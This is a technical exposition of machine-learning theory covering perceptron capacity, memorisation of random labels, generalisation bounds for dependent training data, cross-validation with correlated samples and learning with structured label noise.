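Balanced signs arise in transductive learning, where the learner knows in advance which inputs it will have to label. The learner sees the labels of a randomly chosen half of n fixed inputs and must predict the rest. Assigning +1 to each test input and −1 to each training input gives exactly the shuffled signs. The largest gap between test and training error in the class is therefore, on average, twice the permutational complexity of the zero-one losses. No ghost sample is needed, since the second half of the data already exists.

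Unlike ordinary Rademacher complexity, this quantity depends on the true labels. Suppose the four inputs are photographs of two cats and two dogs, and the class contains only two classifiers, one that always predicts "cat" and one that always predicts "dog". One time in three, the training half contains both cats or both dogs. One classifier then makes no training errors and gets every test photograph wrong, so the gap is 1. Otherwise the gap is 0, so the largest gap averages one third. If all four photographs show cats, the gap is always 0. Independent signs give 0.375 in both cases, because multiplying them by the labels doesn't change their distribution, whereas multiplying balanced signs by the labels can leave unequal numbers of positive and negative signs.

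El-Yaniv and Pechyony's transductive Rademacher complexity, an older measure, uses independent signs rather than correlated ones. *Transductive Rademacher Complexity and its Applications* (2014) defines it by independently assigning +1, −1 or 0 to each input in the full set. When the set is split in half, the probabilities are one quarter, one quarter and one half. *Even Sharper Bounds for Transductive Learning and Its Applications* (2026) also distinguishes these independent three-valued signs from a random balanced split.

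### How much information correlated labels carry

If a single coin flip sets the label for all the examples in a group of m, then n labels contain n/m bits of information instead of n. For the 1,000 animal photographs, in groups of 10, that is 100 bits.

This saving requires the model to recognise the groups from the inputs. If the experimenter divides the 1,000 photographs into groups of ten at random and flips one coin per group, the labels are just as correlated for anyone who has the list of groups. Without the list, specifying the labels still takes about 992 bits, because a model would have to store which photographs belong together.

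Information and norm can also move in opposite directions. Two labels carry 1.47 bits whether their correlation is 0.8 or −0.8, because in both cases the first label predicts the second with 90% accuracy. For the two similar photographs, however, the average squared length is 2.00 at a correlation of 0.8 and 9.11 at −0.8. The number of bits measures how unpredictable the labels are, whereas the norm also depends on whether their pattern fits the model's features.

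### How many labels a linear classifier can fit

A perceptron is a linear classifier that outputs the sign of a weighted sum of N input numbers. Its weights can be arbitrarily large, so only their number restricts it. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) defines its capacity as the largest number of random inputs for which it can produce at least half of all possible labellings.

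Cover's function counting theorem of 1965 gives the number of labellings exactly. It assumes that the inputs are in general position, which means that no N or fewer of them are linearly dependent. For P such inputs, the number is

C(P, N) = 2 · Σ (P − 1 choose i), summed over i from 0 to N − 1

One can build up this formula by adding one input at a time. Every labelling of the first P inputs can be extended with at least one label for the next. Both labels are possible if the classifier's boundary can pass through the new input while keeping the earlier labels. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point uses up one dimension, so

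C(P + 1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N − 1)

With two weights, a perceptron can produce all 4 labellings of two inputs, 6 of the 8 labellings of three, and 8 of the 16 labellings of four. In general, a perceptron with N weights can produce every labelling of up to N inputs and exactly half the labellings of 2N inputs, so its capacity is 2 examples per weight.

For large N, the share of labellings that a linear classifier with N weights can produce drops steeply around 2N inputs. With 100 weights, the share is 93% for 180 inputs and about 9% for 220. The normal approximation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a set of university notes, implies that the width of this drop, relative to N, shrinks as 1/√N.

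The formula does not depend on how similar the inputs are. If the labels are independent coin flips, all labellings are equally likely, so the capacity is 2 even when the inputs strongly resemble one another. When some labellings are more likely than others, counting the labellings that the perceptron can produce is no longer enough to determine the capacity, because the perceptron may be able to produce most of the likely ones or only a few of them.

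### Capacity when one label is more common

Elizabeth Gardner developed a method for such cases in the late 1980s. Her method calculates the volume of the set of weight vectors that fit all the labels. Each additional example removes part of this set, and the capacity is the number of examples per weight at which the set shrinks to a single point. The calculation uses the replica method from statistical physics and gives a capacity of 2 for independent, balanced labels, matching Cover's result.

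*A theory of learning with constrained weight-distribution* (2022) reproduces Gardner's equations for labels in any proportion. Solving these equations for three cases gives the following values.

| Share of the rarer label | Examples per weight | Bits of label information per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 1.84 |
| 1% | about 19 | about 1.55 |

A perceptron can fit more labels when most of them are the same, but each label carries less information. *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories* (Feng and Brunel, 2021) gives Gardner's capacity as 1/(2f·|ln f|) when the share f of the rarer label is very small. This capacity grows without limit as f goes to zero, while the information per weight falls slowly to about 0.72 bits, so fitting more examples does not mean that the classifier has stored more noise.

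The increase also requires a way to favour one answer. Berg and Engel (1997), in *The cell spectrum of perceptrons with biased patterns*, show that a perceptron with no adjustable threshold needs inputs with a non-zero average, which its weights can use to shift all the outputs in one direction. The size of the average does not matter, because larger weights can compensate for a smaller average.

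Unequal proportions are closely related to correlation. Suppose one coin flip decides whether 90% of the labels will be "cat" or 90% will be "dog", and the experimenter then draws each label separately in those proportions. Overall, each label is equally likely to be "cat" or "dog", but any two have a correlation of 0.8² = 0.64. Gardner (1987) likewise describes the capacity of networks that store patterns with a fixed average m as increasing with the correlation m² between the patterns.

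### Capacity when similar inputs have related labels

López, Schröder and Opper, in *Storage of correlated patterns in a perceptron*, apply Gardner's method to inputs that come in similar pairs. Let R be the similarity of the two inputs if their labels agree, and minus the similarity if they differ. If R is the same for all pairs, the capacity α satisfies

1/α = 1/4 + arccos(R) / 2π

For pairs of photographs with similarity 0.8, the capacity is 2.84 examples per weight if the labels in every pair agree and 1.54 if they always differ. When only some pairs agree, the reciprocal of the capacity is the average of the reciprocals of these two values, weighted by the proportions of pairs that agree and differ. Label correlations of 0.8, 0 and −0.8 therefore give capacities of 2.62, 2 and 1.62, the same order as in the norm calculation. The label information at capacity is about 1.92, 2 and 1.19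 bits per weight. Compared with uncorrelated labels, positive correlation lets the perceptron fit more labels with almost the same amount of information, while negative correlation reduces both the number of labels and the information it can fit.

If groups of m identical inputs share a label, fitting one input fits the whole group, so the capacity is 2m. If the inputs in each pair are instead almost identical but have opposite labels, the boundary has to pass between them, and so almost exactly through both, which uses up one dimension per pair. P/2 pairs leave N − P/2 dimensions, in which the boundary must still put each input on its correct side. This adds one independent requirement per pair, and all P/2 can be met up to P/2 = 2(N − P/2), or P = 4N/3, so the capacity falls from 2 to 4/3. By Cover's theorem, it cannot fall below 1 as long as the inputs are in general position.

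López and colleagues confirmed the formula for pairs in simulations with 100 weights. They did not check whether the replica solution behind the formula is stable. They expected similar results for simple multilayer networks but did not calculate them.

Labels can be hard to fit even if they are independent of one another. In *Training a perceptron by a bit sequence*, Schröder, Kinzel and Kanter placed random bits on a ring and trained a perceptron to predict each bit from the N bits before it. The labels are independent, but each one also appears as an input in N other examples. The measured capacity was 1.70 ± 0.02. With the same inputs but new random labels, the capacity returned to 2. Breaking the ring into a line, which weakens the dependence, gave 1.82. A test for correlation among the labels would not detect this difficulty, because it arises from the relation between labels and inputs.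 Schröder and colleagues could not solve the case analytically, so these values come only from simulation.

### One random label for all copies of a photograph

Data augmentation creates correlated random labels in neural network training. If a photograph has a random label, every cropped, flipped or recoloured copy gets the same label. The copies resemble one another, so the labels are correlated across similar inputs.

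*The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* examines what networks learn from such labels. The main network has an encoder, which turns an image into features, and a small "projector", which turns the features into a label. The researchers trained it on random labels with strong augmentation, including random crops, colour changes and blends of two images and their labels. To test the encoder, they classified each test image by the correct labels of the 20 training images with the most similar features. The table shows the accuracy in per cent for a ResNet18.

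| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 40.6 | 16.6 | 4.6 |
| Random labels | 12.4 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Random labels, augmentation | 76.2 | 42.7 | 33.4 |
| True labels | 83.6 | 50.5 | 38.3 |
| True labels, augmentation | 91.3 | 68.2 | 46.6 |

Without augmentation, training on random labels made the features worse than those of an untrained network. With augmentation, the features became nearly as useful as those learned from true labels without augmentation, although the network still fitted every random label of the original images. The projector memorised the random labels, and its layers separated the true classes no better than chance. The true labels were used only to test the features, so the network had learned which images look alike without learning their true labels.

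Training took much longer than usual. Neither the training loss nor feature quality improved for about 3,000 epochs, and then both improved rapidly.

The researchers also compared shared and separate labels by making a fixed number of altered copies of each CIFAR-10 image and giving the copies either one random label per image or a new random label each. With separate labels, the training loss after 5,000 epochs rose with the number of copies, until the network could no longer fit the labels in that time. With shared labels, more copies led to better features, which eventually surpassed those of the untrained network. Separate labels for 50 copies of each image would carry 50 times as many bits as shared labels, because adding copies adds no bits when the label is shared.

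According to the paper, the network cannot memorise so many copies one by one, so it has to learn features that stay nearly the same when an image is altered. Measurements of the features support this. The researchers divided the distance between the features of two copies of an image by the typical distance between those of different images. This ratio was 0.87 in the untrained network, 0.99 after training on random labels, and 0.68 after training on random labels with augmentation. It is less certain that limited capacity forces the change, because the experiment fixed the training time, and a network that fails to fit separate labels in 5,000 epochs might succeed later.

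Another experiment replaced the altered copies of each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with 50 independent images of the same true class. With true labels, the accuracy was 82.7%, compared with 69.7% for ordinary augmentation. With random labels, it was only 12.4%, compared with 54.7% for ordinary augmentation.

The paper treats this as equivalent to fitting random labels on the full training set without augmentation. There are many groups of cats, each with its own random label, and nothing in a photograph of a cat shows which group it belongs to. The network would have to memorise the groups as well as their labels, as in the example with randomly chosen groups. Altered copies of one photograph avoid this problem because they are recognisably the same picture.

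## Generalisation bounds when training examples depend on one another

The Rademacher bound on the generalisation gap assumes independent training examples, but many data sets violate this assumption. Ten photographs of one animal resemble one another, and so do successive readings from one sensor. Dagan and colleagues mention a US study that asked students in grades 7 to 12 to name up to ten friends and answer hundreds of questions about their lives. Because friends influence each other, one student's answers carry information about another's.

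In the results below, each example still has marginal distribution D, and test examples are independent of the training sample unless stated otherwise.

### The two steps that fail

When training examples depend on one another, two steps of the classical proof are no longer justified: randomly swapping examples between the training sample and the ghost sample, and using McDiarmid's inequality to pass from the average over samples to a single sample.

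The bound can fail badly on a sample of 10,000 copies of one example. If the label is a fair coin flip and the class contains only the two constant functions, one of them matches the label on every copy, so it has a training error of 0% and a test error of 50%. The classical formula gives a complexity of 0.008 and a confidence term of 0.041 at δ = 0.05, which would limit the gap between the two errors to about 5 percentage points, but the gap is 50 points for every such sample.

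Lauer (2023), in *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences*, states that the standard VC bound holds unchanged for any dependent sequence. This cannot be true in general, because it would limit the gap for the 10,000 copies to 5.9 points, and the gap can be larger. The error is in the swapping step. Lauer pairs the training examples with a ghost sample of independent examples and argues that the difference between the two losses in each pair is as likely to be positive as negative. This is true of each pair separately, but random swaps require it of all pairs jointly. A constant function's losses on the 10,000 copies are either all 0 or all 1, and swapping half the pairs breaks this pattern.

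*Graph-based Generalization Bounds for Learning Binary Relations* (London, Huang and Getoor, 2013) makes a similar claim about training examples that are pairs, such as two photographs that may or may not show the same animal. The pairs (A, B) and (B, C) are dependent because they share photograph B. If only the first pair is swapped with its ghost partner, the two pairs no longer share a photograph, so the swap does change the joint distribution.

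### Splitting the sample into independent sets

One remedy is to swap only independent examples. Zhang and Amini (2022), in *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence*, survey this approach, which Usunier and colleagues introduced in 2005. The approach starts from a dependency graph, which has a point for each example and a line between any two examples that may depend on each other. Any two groups of examples with no line between them must be independent. The classical proof works within each independent set, which is a set of examples with no lines inside it.

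If 50,000 examples come in 5,000 groups of ten, with dependence only inside the groups, one can number the examples in each group from 1 to 10. The examples that share a number then form a set of 5,000 independent examples. A function's gap on the whole sample is the average of its gaps on the ten sets. The largest gap in the class is therefore at most the average of the largest gaps on the ten sets, even though a different function may have the largest gap on each.

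The general definition gives each independent set Iⱼ a weight wⱼ between 0 and 1, such that the weights of the sets containing any given example add up to 1. The empirical fractional Rademacher complexity is

R̂*(H) = (1/n) Σⱼ wⱼ · E_σ [ sup over h in H of Σ σᵢh(xᵢ), summed over i in Iⱼ ]

The weights are chosen to minimise their total, and this minimum is the graph's fractional chromatic number χ. In the example, all ten weights are 1, so χ = 10, and R̂*(H) is the average of ten ordinary complexities, each computed on 5,000 examples.

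Fractional weights can reduce the total. Suppose five examples form a ring and each depends on its two neighbours. Splitting them into independent sets takes three sets, for a total of 3. The ring also contains five pairs of non-neighbours, and each example belongs to two of these pairs. Giving each pair a weight of ½ therefore covers every example and reduces the total to χ = 2.5.

For classes with outputs of ±1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

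test error ≤ training error + R̂*(H) + 3·√( χ · ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

Dependence replaces n with n/χ. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the confidence term is 0.018 if the examples are independent and 0.058 if they come in dependent groups of ten. For a norm ball of radius 10 and feature vectors of length 1, the upper bound on the complexity rises from 0.045 to 0.141.

For these groups, McDiarmid's inequality gives the same increase in the confidence term. Redrawing a group replaces ten examples, which can change the training error by up to 10/n. There are n/10 independent groups, so the sum of the squared changes is (n/10)·(10/n)² = 10/n, compared with 1/n for independent examples. The confidence term is proportional to the square root of this sum, so it grows by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

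χ is at most one more than the largest number of lines at any point, so one doesn't need to know it exactly. In the pairs of photographs, χ is at most 11 if no photograph occurs in more than ten pairs. *Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction* (2025) uses the closely related chromatic number, which counts whole sets, to bound errors in predictions about networks.

Zhang and Amini also give a bound based on the stability of the learning algorithm instead of the complexity of the class. If removing one training example never changes the loss on any input by more than β, the expected gap between training and test error is at most 2β(Δ + 1), where Δ is the largest number of examples linked to any one example in the dependency graph. The factor Δ + 1 appears because a training example is comparable to a new one only after it and the examples that depend on it, up to Δ + 1 in total,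 are removed from the training set.

The main weakness of these bounds is that a dependency graph shows which examples may be dependent but not how strongly. Ten photographs with barely related labels loosen the bounds as much as ten copies of the same photograph. If every example depends slightly on every other, no independent set has more than one member, so χ = n and the confidence term is about 4 at δ = 0.05 for any sample size. *Online-to-PAC generalization bounds under graph-mixing dependencies* (2024) combines dependency graphs with a measure of how dependence fades, but its bounds still become trivial for a graph with a chromatic number of n/2.

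### When many dependencies are weak

Dagan and colleagues measure the strength of dependence instead. They have social networks in mind, where chains of friends may connect everyone, but each person's influence on any other is small. For each pair of examples i and j, they define a log-influence, which is

¼ · ln [ P(zᵢ, zⱼ)·P(zᵢ′, zⱼ′) / ( P(zᵢ′, zⱼ)·P(zᵢ, zⱼ′) ) ]

maximised over all values of the two examples, with the other examples held fixed at whatever values make the expression largest. Here z stands for an input together with its label. The log-influence is zero if the two examples are independent once the others are known. The log-coefficient of the sample is the largest total log-influence between any one example and all the others.

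For a sample of two examples with independent inputs and fair-coin labels that agree 70% of the time, the log-coefficient is ½·ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.42. It rises to ½ at about 73% agreement and to 1.10 at 90%.

If the log-coefficient α is below ½, Dagan and colleagues prove that the largest gap in the class is, on average, at most

C · (Gaussian complexity of the losses) / √(1 − 2α)

where C is a universal constant. Gaussian complexity, which uses independent normal variables instead of random signs, exceeds the Rademacher complexity by at most a factor proportional to ln n. If 50,000 people all influence one another slightly, with a log-coefficient of 0.4, the factor 1/√(1 − 2α) is only 2.2. The fractional bound would be vacuous in this case because every pair is dependent. However, the theorem does not give the value of C, so it shows how the gap shrinks with more data but cannot certify a particular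 model.

The result does not cover the groups in which one coin flip sets the label on all ten photographs of an animal, because the theorem requires every combination of labels to have positive probability and some combinations are impossible in these groups. Fractional complexity handles them easily, so the two methods suit different kinds of dependence.

### How the signs become correlated

Like the classical proof, this one begins with a ghost sample, here with the same internal dependence as the training sample, and uses independent coin flips to decide which pairs to swap. Dagan and colleagues then consider the probability of each pattern of swaps given the two resulting mixed samples, rather than assuming that swaps leave the joint distribution unchanged.

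For the two examples whose labels agree 70% of the time, the mixed samples might have the labels (+1, +1) and (−1, −1). If the coin flips swapped both pairs or neither, each original sample had two equal labels, and the probability of drawing those labels is 0.35 · 0.35. If they swapped only one pair, each original sample had two opposite labels, and the probability is 0.15 · 0.15. The two coin flips are therefore equal with probability 0.1225/(0.1225 + 0.0225), or 84%. With independent labels, this probability would be 50%.

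The signs that multiply the losses are thus correlated, and the largest gap is on average at most twice a τ-complexity with these signs. The log-influence between the two signs is 0.85, exactly twice that between the labels. Dagan and colleagues prove that this ratio never exceeds two. If the log-coefficient of the examples is below ½, that of the signs is therefore below 1, small enough for a concentration inequality to apply. Any weighted sum of the signs then has tails no heavier than those of a normal variable with a somewhat larger variance.

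A theorem by Talagrand allows the correlated signs to be replaced with independent normal variables. If the difference between any two functions' scores has tails no heavier than it would have with normal variables, then the average highest score is at most a constant times its value with normal variables. The complexity refers to a mixed sample rather than an original one, and correcting for this introduces at most another factor of 2.

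The condition on the log-coefficient excludes strongly correlated signs, for which the comparison would fail. For example, when a single coin flip sets every sign, the two constant functions have a τ-complexity of 1, however small their Gaussian complexity is.

### Learning without uniform convergence

Dagan and colleagues prove another result under a weaker assumption, Dobrushin's condition from statistical physics. The influence of example j on example i is the largest change in the distribution of i, measured in total variation distance, that changing j alone can cause. The condition requires the total influence on each example to be less than 1. If two coin-flip labels agree 90% of the time, each has an influence of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on the other, so the condition holds even though the log-coefficient is far above ½.

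Under this condition, every class with a finite VC dimension is learnable, meaning that some algorithm achieves nearly the lowest test error in the class. Apart from a factor set by how strongly the examples depend on one another, the algorithm needs only logarithmically more data than it would with independent examples.

The algorithm uses sample compression. It selects k of the n training examples and uses only those to build a function that does at least as well on the whole sample as any function in the class. One-sided thresholds need at most one example, the first above the best cut-off. Fixing the k examples also fixes the function, so the remaining examples can be used to test it. They still satisfy Dobrushin's condition with the same total influence α. Changing the k fixed examples changes, on average, at most kα/(1 − α) of the others. With k = 100 and α = 0.8, that is at most 400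 examples, less than 1% of a sample of 50,000. There are at most nᵏ ways to select the k examples, so making the bound hold for all of them at once adds only a term of order k·ln n.

This guarantee applies to functions built from a few examples. Uniform convergence would also cover functions found in other ways, such as by an optimiser that stops at an arbitrary point. Dagan and colleagues could not prove uniform convergence under Dobrushin's condition and did not know whether it holds for every class with a finite VC dimension. The proof is difficult because the swaps can make the signs more strongly dependent than the examples were. The concentration step still works, since a version of McDiarmid's inequality holds under Dobrushin's condition.

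Dagan and colleagues suspect that the limit of ½ can be raised to 1 for distributions in which the examples interact only in pairs. The general question still appears to be open. *Symmetrization for high dimensional dependent random variables* (2025) proves an approximate version of the swapping step with multipliers that are independent only between blocks. The error term vanishes as the sample grows, but the proof covers sequences in which dependence fades over time, not distributions that satisfy Dobrushin's condition.

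### Time series and effective sample size

In a time series, examples that are far apart are often nearly independent. The mixing coefficient β(a) measures how much knowing the past changes the probabilities of events at least a steps later. Mohri and Rostamizadeh used it in 2009 to prove a Rademacher bound, which Dagan and colleagues restate. The proof cuts a series of n = 2μa examples into 2μ blocks of length a. Examples taken from every other block are far enough apart to be almost independent, so the bound has the complexity of a sample of only μ examples. For losses between 0 and 1, its confidence term is

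√( ln(2/δ′) / (2μ) ), where δ′ = δ − 2(μ − 1)·β(a)

Short blocks leave too much dependence between them and make δ′ negative, while long blocks leave few usable examples. With n = 50,000, blocks of 100 steps give μ = 250. If β(a) = exp(−a/10) and δ = 0.05, the confidence term is then 0.093, compared with about 0.006 if all 50,000 examples were independent.

Dagan and colleagues compare the two approaches on a series in which the interaction between two examples falls slightly faster than the inverse of their distance. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the blocking bound requires 16 times as much data to halve the permitted gap, while theirs requires four times as much, the same as for independent examples. The comparison favours their method because this series satisfies their condition, which many mixing time series do not.

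Blocking treats a series as if each block contained copies of a single example. Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, trace much of this loss to the use of inequalities that depend only on the range of the losses. The sum of k losses between 0 and 1 can be anything from 0 to k, whether or not the losses are dependent. Its variance is more informative. If each loss has variance σ² and any two in a block have correlation r, the variance of the sum is kσ²·(1 + (k − 1)r). The average over independent blocks then fluctuates as much as the average of

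n / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent losses, which is called the effective sample size. For 50,000 examples in groups of ten, it is about 46,000 if r = 0.01, 26,000 if r = 0.1 and 5,000 if r = 1. The fractional bound uses 5,000 in all three cases.

Bernstein's inequality uses the variance in its main term, and the block length appears only in a second term that shrinks as 1/n. But the inequality applies to one function at a time, and extending it to a whole class in the usual way brings the factor k back. Ziemann and colleagues avoid this for the squared loss when the class is convex or contains the function that gives the true average of y for each x. The class must also satisfy a condition that prevents functions with a small average size from having very large values. Many common classes satisfy this last condition, including finite classes, smooth functions and linear regression with suitable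 inputs.

They then study the function with the lowest training loss and measure its squared distance from the best function in the class. After a minimum sample size that depends on how fast the series mixes, this distance is at most a constant times

variance · (d + ln(1/δ)) / n

for a class with d parameters. The full n appears here, without division by the block length. For linear regression with bounded inputs and noise that is unpredictable from the past, the variance is simply that of the noise, exactly as for independent examples. The minimum sample size requires n/k to exceed a multiple of d + ln(1/δ), so the loss from blocking affects when the guarantee begins to hold but not how fast the error falls afterwards.

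In general, the variance in the formula includes correlations between examples. If every example occurs ten times, the variance is ten times as large, so the effective sample size is still n/10. The result therefore removes the loss of effective sample size only when blocking overstated the dependence. It also applies only to the function with the lowest training loss, whereas Mohri and Rostamizadeh's bound holds for every function in the class.

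*Generalization Error Bounds on Deep Learning with Markov Datasets* (2022) proves margin bounds for data from a Markov chain, in which each example depends on the past only through the previous one. These bounds shrink at the same rate as those for independent examples, but with a larger constant. *Generalization for slowly mixing processes* (2023) gives a bound in which the mixing time is added to the required sample size instead of multiplying it. This bound holds for large classes, but it requires a very small training error on almost all examples, essentially low-dimensional data and a stronger form of mixing.

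### Which new examples count as new

All these bounds assume that the test example is independent of the training sample. Whether that assumption is appropriate depends on how the model will be used. The difference between the error on independent test examples and the error on dependent ones can be as large as the error itself.

Suppose that 50,000 inputs form 5,000 well-separated blocks of ten neighbours, and one fair coin flip per block sets all ten labels. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new input the label of the closest training input. To test it, a researcher holds out a tenth of the examples at random. Each held-out example has the same label as its nine neighbours, so the classifier can be wrong only if all nine are held out too, which has a probability of about one in a billion. Even if the researcher holds out half of the examples, the expected error is only about 0.1%.

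If the researcher holds out whole blocks instead, the training input closest to each test input belongs to another block, whose label comes from a different coin flip. The test error is then 50%. The training error is zero in both cases, so the generalisation gap is close to zero for test examples from blocks in the training set and 50 percentage points for those from new blocks.

The random hold-out is the right test if the model will only label more inputs from the same 5,000 blocks. On new blocks, the classifier does no better than guessing, but the random hold-out still gives an error near zero. A larger random hold-out does not fix this, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the error on the original blocks.

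### Cross-validation with correlated samples

Cross-validation repeatedly holds out part of the data, so random splits can mislead it in the same way. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples*, calculate the effect for linear regression with a penalty on the squared length of the weights. They study generalised cross-validation (GCV), a shortcut that estimates the test error without holding anything out. It multiplies the training error by

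1 / (1 − p)²

where p is the effective number of parameters per training example. A parameter counts for less than one if the penalty shrinks it. For independent examples, this estimate becomes exact as the numbers of examples and features grow together.

Repeated examples show why GCV fails under dependence. Suppose 50,000 training examples consist of 5,000 distinct ones, each repeated ten times with the same label, and the fitted model has 2,500 effective parameters. GCV uses p = 2,500/50,000 = 0.05 and multiplies the training error by 1.11. But the repetitions do not change the fit or the training error, so the correct value is p = 2,500/5,000 = 0.5, which gives a factor of 4. The GCV estimate is therefore too low by a factor of 3.6.

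Atanasov and colleagues analyse partial correlation in normally distributed data. In one experiment, the correlation between two examples falls by a factor of e for every 100 time steps between them. Ordinary GCV underestimates the test error, while an earlier correction, designed for correlated noise but independent inputs, overestimates it. Neither identifies the best strength for the penalty. Atanasov and colleagues derive a new estimator, CorrGCV, which matches the measured test error. It requires an estimate of how the examples are correlated, which is easier to get for a time series whose statistics do not change.

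CorrGCV works only if the noise in the labels has the same correlations as the inputs. Otherwise, the test error is not proportional to the training error, and no estimator of this kind can be exact without knowing the noise level. If the inputs are uncorrelated, correlations in the noise make no difference to the test error. If the inputs are correlated but the noise is independent, noise adds more to the test error of a model that has more parameters than examples and fits every label. For inputs in pairs with correlation 0.8, it adds 2.8 times as much as for uncorrelated inputs. Two similar inputs then often have quite different noise, and fitting both labels takes large weights, as it did for similar photographs with opposite labels.

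For the time series studied, correlation does not change the rate at which the test error falls as the training set grows, although it may change the error at any given size.

These results apply to test points that are independent of the training data. When a test point is correlated with the training data, and the noise has the same correlations as the inputs, the expected error is always lower than on an independent point. Atanasov and colleagues find that it is approximately 1 − ρ times as large, where ρ is the share of the test input's variance that the training inputs can predict. If correlations fall by a factor of e every 100 steps, a point τ steps after the end of training has ρ = exp(−2τ/100). The error is then about 10% of its long-run value five steps after training ends, 86% after 100 steps and 98% after 200. A test on the next five steps is accurate for a model that will only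 forecast five steps ahead, but it understates the long-run error about tenfold.

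## Label errors that follow a pattern in the inputs

A test set can be misleading when its labels contain the same mistakes as the training labels, even if all examples are independent. If the annotator who labelled every small dog as a cat labelled both sets, a model could learn that rule with no generalisation gap and still be wrong about the intended labels.

### Two ways to get 20% of the labels wrong

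In a large collection of photographs, half show cats and half show dogs. Two fifths of the dogs are puppies, so puppies make up 20% of the collection. Two teams of annotators each get 20% of the labels wrong. The first team mislabels photographs at random, while the second labels every puppy "cat" and makes no other mistakes.

Suppose a learner can tell cats, adult dogs and puppies apart, and gives each group its most common training label. With random flips, about 80% of the labels in each group are correct, so the most common label is almost certainly correct. Even with only 25 training photographs in a group, the chance that most of its labels are wrong is less than 1 in 2,000. With the other team's labels, the most common label for puppies is "cat".

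| | Random flips | Every puppy labelled "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong training labels | 20% | 20% |
| Training error | 20% | 0% |
| Test error, labels from the same team | 20% | 0% |
| Generalisation gap | 0 | 0 |
| Test error, correct labels | about 0% | 20% |

The learner with 20% training error has found the truth, while the learner with no training errors is wrong about every puppy. More photographs from the second team would only confirm the mistake. (A learner that memorised the random flips would make additional errors on new photographs.)

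No algorithm can discover the second team's mistake from its labels alone, because the data would look the same if the labels were right and "cat" included puppies. To detect the mistake, an algorithm would need either some correctly labelled puppies or an assumption about how errors arise.

### What the Rademacher bound guarantees here

The distribution D in the bound includes the annotators' habits, so "test error" means disagreement with new labels from the same team. The bound guarantees that a model that mostly agrees with the team's labels on the training set will also mostly agree with them on new inputs, but it does not limit how often the model disagrees with the intended labels.

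Relating a model's error on the annotators' labels to its error on correct labels requires information about the annotators. If the annotators are wrong on a share q of inputs and the model disagrees with them on a share a, its error on correct labels is between |q − a| and q + a. Suppose the second team is wrong on 20% of photographs and the bound limits the gap between training and test error to 5 percentage points. A model that fits all of that team's labels then disagrees with the team on at most 5% of new photographs, so its error on correct labels is between 15% and 25%.

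The same bound gives a much better result for the first team. A training error of 20% means at most 25% disagreement with new labels. When 20% of labels are flipped at random, the earlier formula gives this disagreement as 0.2 + 0.6e, where e is the clean error, so e is at most 8.3%. This conversion is valid only if the flips do not depend on the photograph, which the bound cannot be used to check.

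### Noise models and recovery of the truth

A noise model describes how the observed label ỹ depends on the correct label y and the input x. Under symmetric noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong, and all wrong classes are equally likely. Under class-conditional noise, the chance depends on the correct class but not on the individual input. A single transition matrix T then describes the errors, where Tᵢⱼ is the probability that an example of class i gets label j. Under input-dependent noise, every input can have its own transition matrix.

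Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, analyse class-conditional noise with two classes. Let ρ₊ be the share of cats labelled "dog" and ρ₋ the share of dogs labelled "cat". Then

P(ỹ = cat | x) = ρ₋ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) · P(y = cat | x)

If the two rates add up to less than 1, we can solve this equation for the clean probability on the right. If they add up to 1, the observed labels contain no information about the species.

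For example, suppose 10% of cat photographs are labelled "not cat" (ρ₊ = 0.1) and 30% of other photographs are labelled "cat" (ρ₋ = 0.3). If a blurred photograph would get the label "cat" 60% of the time, its clean probability of being a cat is (0.6 − 0.3)/0.6, or one half. A learner that predicts the more common observed label would wrongly predict "cat" for photographs with a clean probability between one third and one half.

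Liu and Tao correct for this by weighting the loss on each training example by

P(y = ỹ | x) / P(ỹ | x)

which is the probability that the observed label would be correct for this input, divided by the probability of observing it. For the blurred photograph, a "cat" label gets weight 0.83 and a "dog" label 1.25, so the two count equally on average. The expected weighted loss on noisy labels then equals the ordinary loss on correct ones, whichever loss function one uses. Liu and Tao also prove a Rademacher bound that applies to the clean loss. The noise multiplies its complexity term by at most 1/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋), which is 1.67 in this example. The proof assumes that both noise rates and the probabilities P(ỹ | x) are known.

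One can estimate the noise rates from the noisy data if some inputs, called anchor points, certainly belong to one class. By the equation above, the probability of the label "dog" is never below ρ₊, and it equals ρ₊ for a photograph that certainly shows a cat. The noise rate ρ₊ is therefore the lowest probability of the label "dog" over all photographs.

Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Meta Transition Adaptation for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*, object that anchor points are hard to identify in practice. They instead use a small set of correctly labelled examples, and adjust the transition matrix until a classifier trained with it does well on this set. They prove that the estimate converges to the true matrix under mild conditions. Their Rademacher bound limits the loss on the noisy labels after the matrix has converted the classifier's predictions into predictions of those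 labels, so any conclusion about the true labels depends on the matrix being correct.

The anchor-point method fails on the mislabelled puppies because it assumes that all dogs have the same chance of a wrong label. On average, the second team labels 40% of dogs and no cats incorrectly, so the rates add up to less than 1, as required. But the team never labels an adult dog "cat", so the lowest probability of that label among all photographs is zero, and the method gives a noise estimate of zero.

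If each input has one correct label out of two, the majority label is correct wherever the error rate is below one half, even when the noise depends on the input. The overall error rate is therefore a poor predictor of a learner's error. If puppies make up 20% of photographs and annotators mislabel 60% of them and nothing else, only 12% of all labels are wrong, but a learner that follows the majority label gets every puppy wrong. If annotators instead mislabel 40% of every group, the same learner makes almost no errors, given enough data.

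### Human errors on CIFAR-10

*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) compares human label errors with synthetic ones. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled each CIFAR-10 training image, and Wei and colleagues made several training sets from these labels. One uses the majority label, another uses a single worker's label for each image, and a "worst" set uses a wrong label whenever any of the three workers gave one.

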